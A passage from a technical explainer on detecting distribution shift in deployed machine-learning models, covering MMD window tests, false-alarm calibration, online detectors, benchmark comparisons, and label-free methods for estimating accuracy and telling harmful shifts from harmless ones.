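With a window of 500 loans, *a* is 0.2 after one day, and the squared MMD is 4% of its full value. It reaches 25% after two and a half days and 100% after five. A large shift may trigger an alarm on the first day, but a small one may not trigger an alarm until five days have passed.

A monitor that tracks the model's errors has the great advantage of measuring harm directly, but it has to wait for labels. With a window of 500 loans, an input detector fills its window on day 5 after the shift, when the lender makes the 500th loan. An error monitor fills its window on day 35, when the lender learns that loan's outcome. In those 30 days, the lender makes another 3,000 loans. The input detector's head start always equals the label delay, so it matters less when windows are long. With 5,000 loans per window, the input detector takes 50 days and the error monitor takes 80.

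### A fixed or a moving reference

The reference window can stay fixed, usually on data from the model's training period, or it can move just behind the current window. A moving reference can miss slow change. Suppose the mean of one input rises by 0.005 standard deviations a day, and the lender compares each week's 700 loans with the previous week's. The two weekly means differ by 0.035 standard deviations. For a normal input and a kernel bandwidth of 1, the true squared MMD is 0.0002, but the biased score averages 0.0012 for windows of this size even with no shift. The test would detect the drift little more often than it gives false alarms. After 200 days, the input has moved by one standard deviation, and its squared MMD from a fixed reference is 0.18.

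A detector with a fixed reference can keep raising alarms about a harmless shift. If an advertising campaign brings in more borrowers from a region where the model works equally well, every later window will differ from the training data. With the alarm already sounding, the lender may not notice when a harmful shift happens too. With a moving reference and windows of 500 loans, the alarms stop within about ten days, once both windows contain only new loans.

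Resetting a fixed reference after an alarm also stops repeated alarms, but this is safe only if someone has checked that the model works on the new inputs. Otherwise, a harmful shift can become part of the reference. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) keeps the reference fixed to detect departures from the model's training data. Running a moving reference alongside the fixed one helps to date a sudden change.

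### Test frequency and alarm threshold

A detector that tests every hour runs 720 tests in a 30-day month. At the 5% level, it gives an average of 720 × 0.05 = 36 false alarms a month, compared with 1.5 for a daily test. The hourly alarms tend to come in runs because consecutive windows of 500 loans share about 99% of their contents, so one unusual batch of loans can trigger repeated alarms for days.

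Setting the average time between false alarms is more useful for a monitor than setting the significance level of each test. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) gives the two standard measures. The average run length is the expected time until the first alarm when nothing changes. The expected detection delay is the expected time from a change to the alarm, given that no false alarm came first. If every test had the same probability α of a false alarm, whatever the earlier results, the average run length would be 1/α tests, or 20 hours for hourly tests at α = 5%. An average run length of 30 days would require α = 1/720, or about 0.14%. Each test would then need at least 719 random shuffles, because fewer could not produce a p-value that low.

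Overlapping windows make this calculation inaccurate. A window that has just passed a test will probably pass the next one, so the true run length is longer than 1/α by an unknown amount. Cobb and colleagues set the thresholds by simulation instead:

1. Choose the desired run length and set α to one divided by it.
2. Split the reference data at random into a reference window and a short artificial stream of 2W − 1 inputs, where W is the length of the current window.
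3. Slide the current window along the stream, recording the score at each step, and repeat with thousands of random splits.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the streams exceed it. Discard those streams, set the second threshold from the rest, and continue.

Discarding streams accounts for the overlap, because each threshold applies only to streams that passed every earlier test. The threshold stops changing after W tests.

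With 1,000 reference inputs and a window of 25, the average run length came within about 1% of targets from 128 to 1,024 steps. An earlier MMD monitor, the B-statistic, missed its targets by 20% to 25% on average. The better calibration did not slow detection. Cobb and colleagues also tested their method on tissue scans, with 20,000 scans from three hospitals as reference data. The average run length was 4,949, against a target of 5,000. When the scans came from a fourth hospital, where cancer classifiers do worse, the method raised an alarm after an average of 53 scans, about half the window length of 100.

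### After an alarm

A test run an hour after an alarm uses nearly the same loans, so a second alarm adds little evidence. The lender could pause until the window contains only new loans, which takes five days, and then test again. If the two tests were independent, the probability of a false alarm on both would be 0.05², or 0.25%. They share a reference window, which makes them somewhat dependent, so the real probability is higher. Five days may be too long to wait if the first score was very high. Recording scores during the pause is also sensible, in case there is a second shift.

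### Correlated and seasonal inputs

Permutation tests and the simulated thresholds above both assume independent inputs, but consecutive sensor readings usually resemble each other. If the correlation is 0.9 between adjacent readings and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the variance of a long window's mean is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be for independent readings. A window of 500 readings therefore estimates the mean only about as precisely as 26 independent readings would.

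Shuffling breaks up the runs of similar readings, so the means of shuffled windows are much closer together than those of real windows. Ordinary fluctuations then look like shifts. In this example, a permutation test comparing the two means at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 65% of the time.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, leave the inputs in order and give them random weights instead. For two windows of n inputs, define

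h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

The average of h over all i and j is the biased squared MMD. The wild bootstrap simulates scores under the null hypothesis by computing

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ WᵢWⱼ h(i, j)

many times with different random weights, which follow

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ

where each εₜ is an independent standard normal draw. The weights average zero, so they cancel out any consistent difference between the windows. Neighbouring weights are similar over about l steps, which preserves the effect of correlation between neighbouring inputs. The test sounds an alarm if the real score exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. Its false alarm rate approaches 5% as the windows grow, provided that the series is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and its correlations fade quickly enough. In practice, l should exceed the time over which inputs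 are correlated but be much shorter than the window.

The wild bootstrap alone does not handle seasonality, because a seasonal series is not stationary. An electricity company that compares July with January will find a real difference of no practical interest. It could instead compare July with the previous July, subtract the usual seasonal pattern, or use windows that cover whole cycles.

Another way to handle daily and weekly cycles is to shuffle blocks of data instead of single readings. The company could take two one-week windows and swap whole days between them, exchanging Mondays only with Mondays and so on. There are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, or 64 if the order of the windows is ignored, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. This works if days are roughly independent after matching by weekday. The block bootstrap is similar but draws the blocks with replacement. Both methods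 need many blocks, so they take longer to give an answer.

### Online versions of the MMD

Repeating the full MMD test after every input wastes computation, since most of the similarities between inputs have not changed. Cobb and colleagues store the sums of these similarities and update only the terms for the input that enters the window and the one that leaves. The computation per step then grows linearly with the size of the reference data instead of quadratically.

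Other methods don't rely on a single window length. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) groups past inputs into buckets whose sizes are powers of two, merging any two buckets of equal size. After 13 inputs, the buckets hold the oldest eight, the next four and the latest one. The method stores the total similarity within each bucket and between buckets, so it can quickly calculate the MMD between the inputs before and after each bucket boundary. In this example, it compares the first eight inputs with the last five, and the first 12 with the last one. To limit memory, it keeps only a sample of the inputs in each bucket. On six benchmark datasets, it had a better overall balance of missed changes and false alarms than six other detectors.

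A third approach keeps a running average of the kernel features, with less weight on older inputs. If each step multiplies the old weights by a forgetting factor λ, the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − λ) inputs, or 100 for λ = 0.99. NEWMA, a detector from 2020, compares two such averages with different memories and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Jiang and Bodenham adjust λ after every input. The memory lengthens while new inputs resemble the average and shortens when they do not, which suits streams where the size and speed of the next change are unknown. In their experiments on simulated and real data, this method performed better than several leading kernel methods with fixed memories. Their method also assumes that inputs are independent.

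### What other detectors respond to

The MMD is one of several ways to compare two windows. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests take less compute, and they did at least as well in the image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. Kalinke and colleagues describe D3, a detector that works like the domain classifier in those experiments. It trains a classifier on two consecutive sliding windows and reports a shift when the classifier separates them well.

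*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a detector that monitors the deployed model's confidence. From the reference data, it calculates about ten confidence thresholds and a lower bound on the share of inputs that should exceed each. If at least 40% of inputs should exceed a threshold and only 25% of the current window does, the shortfall is 0.15. The detector's score is the average shortfall over all the thresholds. Once it has the thresholds and bounds, it no longer needs the reference data.

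| Detector | Responds to | Can miss | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | any difference in the joint distribution, given a suitable kernel and enough data | small shifts among many variables | d(m² + mk + k²), times the number of shuffles if each starts afresh |
| Separate KS tests | a change in any single variable | changes only in how variables move together | d(m log m + k log k) |
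| Classifier | differences that the classifier can learn | subtle differences in short windows | depends on the classifier |
| Coverage | falls in the model's confidence | shifts that leave confidence unchanged or raise it | k |

Here m is the number of reference inputs, k is the length of the current window, and d is the number of variables. With a simulated reference set of a million inputs and a window of ten, the KS tests took 95 seconds and the coverage method took less than a thousandth of a second.

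The coverage method was also better at detecting shifts in short windows. Bar-Shalom and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs with noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes, and used two collections of unusual images. They measured the probability that a shifted window scores higher than an unshifted one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random. With a ResNet50 image classifier and windows of ten images, the probability was 78% for the coverage method, 75% for the MMD on the network's internal features, and 61% for KS tests on its class probabilities. With windows of 50, the figures were 95%, 87% and 87%, in the same order. The KS tests reached 99% with windows of 500. The MMD was at a disadvantage because its computational demands limited it to 1,000 reference images, while the other methods used 49,000.

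These results do not establish the coverage method's false alarm rate. Its significance test treats the ten threshold comparisons for each input as separate observations, although they all come from the same confidence value. Setting the method's alarm threshold by simulation would be safer.

Splitting the data into batches can also reduce the computation the MMD needs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calculates a distance for each of n batches and applies a t-test to the results. This removes the need for shuffles and for comparisons between batches. For the MMD, it reduces the computation by a factor of about n times the number of shuffles, which is 100,000 for 100 batches and 1,000 shuffles. However, the test is less sensitive with the same data. In the paper's simulations, the MMD generally missed fewer shifts when the data was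 split into fewer, larger batches.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Researchers have recently compared detectors on aerial photographs and on data streams with artificial shifts. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026) trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only the classes the collections shared. Accuracy fell in every case. ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 97.5% to 88.2% on one collection and from 98.2% to 84.4% on the other. The largest model, a vision transformer, lost 4.6 and 7.4 percentage points.

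They then ran eight window tests from two software libraries on the classifiers' internal features, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with longer windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up the differences between two cumulative curves, detected most shifts even with 16 images. A test using the Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, needed longer windows. Results varied between classifiers and collections, so the best detector for one case might not suit another. The detection rate covers only shifted windows, so a detector that always sounded an alarm would score 100%.

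Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that judge each image separately, which avoids waiting for a window to fill. These took between 0.1 and 3.7 milliseconds per image but were much less reliable. With ResNet-18 and the collection that caused the larger drop, the settings that caught 95% of shifted images also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones. The study's timings for window tests exclude the time spent collecting images. A drone that takes a photograph every two seconds needs about two minutes to collect 64, probably far longer than the test takes.

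Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (June 2026). To know exactly when each shift happened, they shuffled the data to remove any existing shifts and added one at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of shift, with both sudden and gradual versions. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before a deadline set 500 to 2,500 inputs after the shift ended. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

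The four types of shift were reordering the input variables, removing all inputs above the median of one variable, removing some examples of one class, and relabeling one class as another. The table gives F1 scores for sudden shifts. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of shifts detected, and has a maximum of 1.

| Detector | Monitors | Variables reordered | Upper half removed | Class made rarer | Labels changed |
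|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | errors | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | errors | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| GMA | errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent. GMA detected nearly every shift, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Most detectors did worse on gradual shifts.

ABCD(X) uses only inputs, so it could not have detected the changed labels. Its failure when the upper half of a variable's values disappeared is more surprising, because the inputs changed greatly. It probably failed because it compresses the inputs and monitors how well it can reconstruct them. The remaining inputs resemble ones it has already seen, so it still reconstructs them well. A KS test should find this shift easily. For a continuous variable, the share of inputs below the old median rises from 50% to 100%,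 a gap of 0.5. With 500 inputs per window, a gap of about 0.12 is enough for an alarm, even after correcting for 50 variables. An input detector's score on one type of shift is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

The benchmark also assumes that labels arrive immediately. The lender's labels arrive 3,000 loans late, after the longest deadline for detecting sudden shifts, so every error-based detector would score zero. The benchmark's data are shuffled, so the results do not show how well the detectors work on correlated or seasonal inputs.

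### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that detecting drift, their term for any distribution shift, is an ill-posed problem. A detector compares windows of data, they say, so its result depends on where the windows begin and end as well as on the process that generates the data. They add that nobody can check the result on live data, because the true times of the shifts are unknown. In their experiments, models retrained on a schedule, regardless of drift, often did better than models with detectors.

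They illustrate the first point with a normal distribution whose mean rises by 1 every ten time steps, reaching 10 after 100 steps. To compare the start with the end, a detector must split the period in two. If the split is near the start, the samples before it represent the first distribution accurately, but the samples after it mix the last distribution with earlier ones. A split near the end has the opposite effect, and a split in the middle mixes distributions on both sides.

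The example is correct, but it concerns how well the windows describe the start and end distributions, not whether the windows differ. With the ten levels from 0 to 9, a split in the middle gives average means of 2 and 7, and a split after nine levels gives 4 and 9. Wherever the split falls between levels, the averages differ by 5, which is five times the standard deviation at each level. The choice of split affects how much data each side has, but any reasonable choice would reveal a change this large. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that they are not commenting on whether a detector would find the change.

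Seasonal data support their argument better. If the lender has different customers at weekends, comparing Friday with Saturday finds a shift, but comparing two whole weeks does not. Both results are correct because they concern different pairs of distributions. The question "Has the distribution changed?" is indeed ill-posed unless someone specifies the periods to compare. But whether this week's loans come from the same distribution as the model's training loans has a definite answer, and a test of it can have a known false alarm rate. The operator should therefore choose the windows to suit the decision, before looking at the results. If the date of a possible change is unknown, methods like Kalinke and colleagues' can check many splits, using a threshold that allows for the number of comparisons.

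A model's improvement after an alarm does not prove that the alarm was correct, because any alarm that leads to retraining gives the model newer data. But an operator can measure false alarms on reference data and add artificial shifts to see which ones the detector misses, as Cobb and colleagues and Cerqueira and colleagues did. These checks cannot confirm any particular alarm, but they show how far to trust the detector.

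The experiments used 11 data streams. When all the leading methods updated on the same schedule, the most accurate method on every stream was one of two regularly retrained random forests, one trained only on recent examples and the other on all past ones. This is good evidence for using a strong model and retraining it regularly, but much weaker evidence against detectors, because most of them were paired with simpler models. Adding the best version of D3 to naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, improved accuracy on all 11 streams. On seven of them, it was also more accurate than resetting the same classifier on a fixed schedule.

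The schedules also relied on prompt labels. The forests retrained after every 50 to 5,000 examples, depending on the stream, using labels right up to that point. With labels 30 days late, no schedule can adapt the lender's model to last week's shift, but an input detector can at least warn that the new loans look different. Gower-Winter and colleagues' remaining objection, that a yes-or-no alarm does not show whether the change matters to the model, is harder to answer.

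## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

When an input detector raises an alarm, the inputs have probably changed, but the model may be as accurate as before. Suppose an input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true label is y = x, and the model predicts x, so its accuracy is 100%. If the share of 1s rises from 50% to 99%, a good detector will raise an alarm within about 20 inputs, but accuracy is still 100%. If instead the true label becomes y = 1 − x, accuracy falls to 0%, but the inputs are still an even mix of 0s and 1s, so an input detector can't detect the change.

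### The limit on input-only methods

No test on the inputs can detect the reversed rule, just as none could detect the recession that left the lender's applications unchanged. The model's average confidence and the disagreement between two models cannot detect it either, because if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* makes this argument for any unsupervised statistic.

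Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked which changes an operator can detect while labels are late. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, set out the four cases:

| | Relation of label to input changes | Relation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change** | observable | observable |
| **Inputs stay the same** | unobservable | no drift |

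"Observable" here means only that the operator can see a change of some kind. Even a visible change in the inputs does not determine the model's accuracy. Suppose the share of 1s rises to 99%. Accuracy is 100% if the old rule still holds but 1% if the rule reverses only for x = 1, and the inputs look the same in both cases.

Any estimate of harm without labels must therefore assume something about P(y|x). According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), the usual assumption behind input-only detectors is that the inputs and P(y|x) often change together. This may well be true of a particular plant or lender, but only its past labels can show that. Most of the methods below assume covariate shift instead.

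### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier's confidence c(x) is the highest probability it gives to any class. The classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The average confidence over n current inputs then estimates the current accuracy:

Â = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)

Thresholded confidence, a method from 2022, first uses labelled data to choose a threshold t. The share of labelled inputs with confidence above t must equal the model's accuracy on them. The estimate is the share of current inputs above the same threshold:

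Â = (1/n) Σ 1[c(xᵢ) > t]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

A density-ratio correction, also called importance weighting, goes back to the m labelled examples. It gives more weight to those whose inputs have become more common:

Â = (1/m) Σ w(xⱼ) 1[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

In this formula, f is the model, and p and q are the old and current densities of the inputs. An operator can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish current inputs from old ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an input's weight is s/(1 − s), where s is the classifier's estimated probability that the input is current.

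Suppose the short-term lender has 1,000 labelled loans and 1,000 recent loans without labels. Its model predicts whether each borrower will repay and assigns each prediction one of three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Labelled loans | Correct among them | Current loans | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 500 | 0.625 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 200 | 2 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 300 | 3 |

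The model was right on 900 of the labelled loans, or 90%. The three estimates of its current accuracy are:

- averaged confidence: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 81.5%
- thresholded confidence: 70%, because a threshold between 60% and 80% has 900 labelled loans above it, matching the 90% accuracy, and 700 current loans
- density ratio: (0.625 × 760 + 2 × 80 + 3 × 60)/1,000 = 81.5%

If the model's accuracy at each confidence level is unchanged, its true overall accuracy is 81.5% and the thresholded estimate is much too low. If a recession has instead reduced its accuracy at the three levels to 85%, 65% and 50%, its true overall accuracy is 70.5%. The thresholded estimate is then nearly right, and the other two are 11 points too high. The lender cannot tell from the loans alone which case it is in.

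Estimating accuracy from average confidence requires the model to stay calibrated on the current inputs, which an unchanged P(y|x) does not guarantee. Suppose half of the labelled loans with 80% confidence went to returning customers, for whom the model was right 90% of the time, and half to new customers, for whom it was right 70% of the time. If all the current loans at that confidence level go to new customers, accuracy falls to 70% while confidence stays at 80%. A density-ratio correction that included customer type would account for this.

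Thresholded confidence requires the share of inputs above the confidence threshold to still match the accuracy after a shift, and there is no general reason to expect this. The method is useful mainly because neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so an estimate that falls faster than average confidence can be closer to the true accuracy.

The density-ratio correction requires P(y|x) to stay the same and every kind of current input to appear in the labelled history. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. In the example, the 1,000 labelled loans give about as much precision as 620 equally weighted ones. If one type of loan made up 0.1% of the labelled loans and 30% of the current ones, its single labelled example would have a weight of 300 and could change the estimate by 30 points. Capping the weights reduces this noise but biases the estimate towards the old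 mix of inputs.

### Disagreement tests

Reweighting cannot help when current inputs lie outside the labelled history. A disagreement test checks whether the old data leave room for different answers on the new inputs. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2022, works roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of current inputs and the deployed model's predictions for them.
2. Train another model to perform as well as the deployed model on the old data while contradicting its predictions on the batch.
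3. Record the share of the batch on which the two models disagree.
4. Do the same with batches of old inputs held back from training, to find out how much disagreement is normal. Sound an alarm if the current batch produces unusually much.

If models that fit the old data equally well can give opposite answers on the new inputs, the old data provide little reason to trust the deployed model there. But whether a test finds such disagreement depends on which alternative models it can train. Suppose the old inputs lie between 0 and 1, the deployed model predicts class 1 above 0.5, and the new inputs lie between 2 and 3. If the alternatives must also have a single threshold, any model that fits the old data predicts class 1 for every new input, so the test finds no disagreement. If two thresholds are allowed, a model that predicts class 1 only between 0.5 and 1.5 fits the old data perfectly but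 disagrees with the deployed model on every new input.

We cannot tell from the inputs which family of models is right. If class 1 continues above 1.5, the two-threshold test gives a false alarm, but if class 1 ends at 1.5, the one-threshold test misses a total failure. A neural network is flexible enough to behave like the two-threshold family, so false alarms are the more likely problem in practice.

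Detectron also needs the training data and a new round of training for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both. Their method, D3M, gives the deployed network a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over its class scores instead of a single set of scores. Before deployment, D3M repeatedly draws m held-out inputs and does the following:

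1. Take the network's average prediction ȳᵢ for each input.
2. Draw K alternative sets of predictions by sampling class scores, and then class labels, from the network's output.
3. Compute each set's disagreement rate, (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ ȳᵢ], and keep the highest of the K rates.

These highest rates form a baseline. After deployment, D3M calculates the highest rate for m current inputs and sounds an alarm if it falls in the top α fraction of the baseline. This step needs no labels, training data or further training.

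### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised, two-class version of D3M. This version picks the model whose predictions differ most from the deployed model's, out of all models in a chosen family whose error on the old data is below a limit ε. The guarantees assume that the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed, so they do not cover concept drift.

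Under these assumptions, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the greatest possible disagreement is higher on current inputs than on old ones, the test detects the shift with high probability, given enough inputs. Otherwise, it detects the shift little more often than it raises false alarms, however many inputs it has. This can happen when the deployed model is poorly trained. Many alternative models then do equally well on the old data but already disagree widely with the deployed model there, so the normal level of disagreement is high.

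However, a "false alarm" in this theory means an alarm when no alternative disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old ones. Such an alternative can exist even when the model is perfectly accurate, as in the two-threshold example. One must exist if the model's error has risen and the family contains the true rule, because the true rule fits the old data and disagrees with the model more on the new inputs.

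Nguyen and colleagues also give a condition under which greater disagreement would imply greater error. Some alternative's disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and current inputs (the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event). No real shift can meet this condition, because "the two models disagree" is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The theory therefore limits alarms when the alternatives agree, but not alarms about harmless shifts in general.

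Unlike the idealised version, the practical version of D3M samples a label for each input separately. Its expected disagreement rate is therefore one minus the average probability of the predicted class, after a temperature adjustment that makes the probabilities either more even or less even. This means D3M probably behaves much like a monitor of average confidence and would miss the same shifts.

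### How well disagreement tests work

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and tissue scans from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table shows the share of shifts detected with 10 and 50 inputs. The tests allowed a 10% false alarm rate, so a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would score about 0.10.

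| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| MMD, deep kernel | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
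| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Detectron and D3M were clearly better than the input tests on the two image datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, the three input tests did no better than chance with 50 images. D3M's results on the heart data varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs. D3M also needs careful tuning, because setting the temperature too high triggers an alarm on every batch, whether or not it has shifted.

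All three of these shifts were harmful, so a detector that responded to any shift would have scored well. To test harmless shifts, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M gave few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell sharply and all the methods detected the shift. This is the right kind of experiment, but one hospital dataset is thin evidence that D3M can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

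### Predicting the model's errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the main model's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues point out in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) that this can be easier than predicting the labels, because the error predictor only has to learn which groups of inputs the main model handles badly. Its estimates of error size can be inaccurate, as long as they rank most large errors above most small ones.

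They train the error predictor on labelled data that the main model has not seen. They then use more labelled data to choose two thresholds. A true error above the first counts as high, and an input is flagged if its predicted error is above the second. They choose the pair of thresholds that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping the share of flags that are wrong to at most 20%. After deployment, they track the share of inputs flagged so far.

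Suppose 22% of the lender's labelled loans have high errors, and the predictor flags 20% of all labelled loans, 16% correctly and 4% wrongly. It later flags 35% of current loans. If wrong flags still make up at most 4% of loans, at least 31% of current loans have high errors. Amoukou and colleagues' stricter test compares this 31% with the original 22%. Their more sensitive test compares it with the 16% that the predictor originally caught. This is equivalent to comparing the flagged shares, 35% now and 20% originally, so the more sensitive test is an input-shift detector based on a single number, and it uses labels only to choose that number.

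Both versions subtract margins for random variation and sound an alarm if the remaining increase exceeds the tolerance. The margin for the current data comes from a confidence sequence, a lower bound that, with a chosen probability, holds at all times simultaneously, so the lender can check after every loan without the risk of a false alarm building up.

### Where the error predictor fails

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that wrong flags don't become more common. If an advertising campaign brings in many good borrowers of the kind the predictor wrongly flags, wrong flags could rise from 4% to 19% of loans. The share of loans flagged would then reach 35% without any increase in high errors. In their own experiments, Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the shifts, but in the rest the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than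 one percentage point.

The assumption does not prevent harmful shifts from being missed. In the example with the reversed rule, the main model made no errors on the old data, so a predictor trained on that data predicts no errors for either input, even after the rule reverses. Even without concept drift, the predictor is a model trained on old data and can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the main model.

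Within these limits, the method worked in experiments on four tabular datasets, even though the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. To create shifts, Amoukou and colleagues removed most examples of certain groups from the main model's training data, then gradually returned them in deployment. The more sensitive test detected 83% of the shifts it detected when given true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. As described, the set-up was favourable, because the researchers removed examples only from the main model's training data, so the error predictor could still learn about those groups.

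The results on natural shifts are more informative. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states' data for 2014 to 2018. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the average-error method detected only 1%. Of the test's alarms, 1.9% were false, and alarms came an average of about 430 examples after the shift. An alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one is little reassurance, since the test missed about half of the harmful shifts.

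The researchers also compared their error-predictor method with Detectron on health survey data. With 2,000 or more production examples, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The error-predictor method detected 40% to 74% of harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. With 100 examples, Detectron also raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 cases before any shift had happened. A test calibrated on held-out data from the same distribution should not raise false alarms this often, so the comparison may partly reflect how the researchers set Detectron up.

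### Separating prevalence from image change

Knowing what kind of shift has happened helps an operator choose a response. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities for the new class frequencies may be enough, but the same adjustment can make the probabilities much worse if the shift came from a hospital buying a new scanner.

The clinic with the unexplained rise in fevers could not tell an outbreak from a faulty thermometer because it measured only temperature. Suppose it also records coughs, which affect 60% of infected patients and 20% of the others. When 10% of patients are infected, 24% have a cough. If fevers rose to 31% because an outbreak has infected 30% of patients, the share with a cough should rise to 32%. If the thermometer is faulty, that share should stay at 24%.

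Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, apply the same idea to medical images:

1. Compare the current and reference images in two ways, using black box shift detection on the diagnostic model's outputs and an MMD test on general image features. Stop if neither finds a shift.
2. Estimate the current frequency of the disease from the model's outputs.
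3. Resample the reference images to have that frequency.
4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, conclude that only the images have.

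The features come from a network trained on images without labels, which matters because a diagnostic network keeps mainly what it needs for the diagnosis. Comparing the model's outputs was the best way to detect changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients in chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams, comparing outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while comparing features from any trained network detected at least 80%.

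Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts by resampling real X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average with 500 images, and 95% with 1,000. It identified changes of scanner or site 89% of the time with 500 images or 250 mammogram exams. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the procedure was right 85% of the time on average, but only 75% to 79% in some datasets.

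The procedure's weak point is the second step. If a new scanner makes the model classify healthy tissue as diseased, the estimated frequency of disease will rise, just as the faulty thermometer would raise the clinic's estimate of infections. The resampled reference may then match the current outputs while the features still differ, and the procedure would report a mixed shift when only the scanner had changed. The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it has no category for concept drift. It does not measure harm either, so a hospital that detects an image shift still has to check whether its model classifies the new images correctly.

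### Separating population change from faulty pipelines

Inputs can also change because the software that prepares them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users start listening less, their recorded activity falls and more of them are likely to leave. If the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way, but users are no more likely to leave than before.

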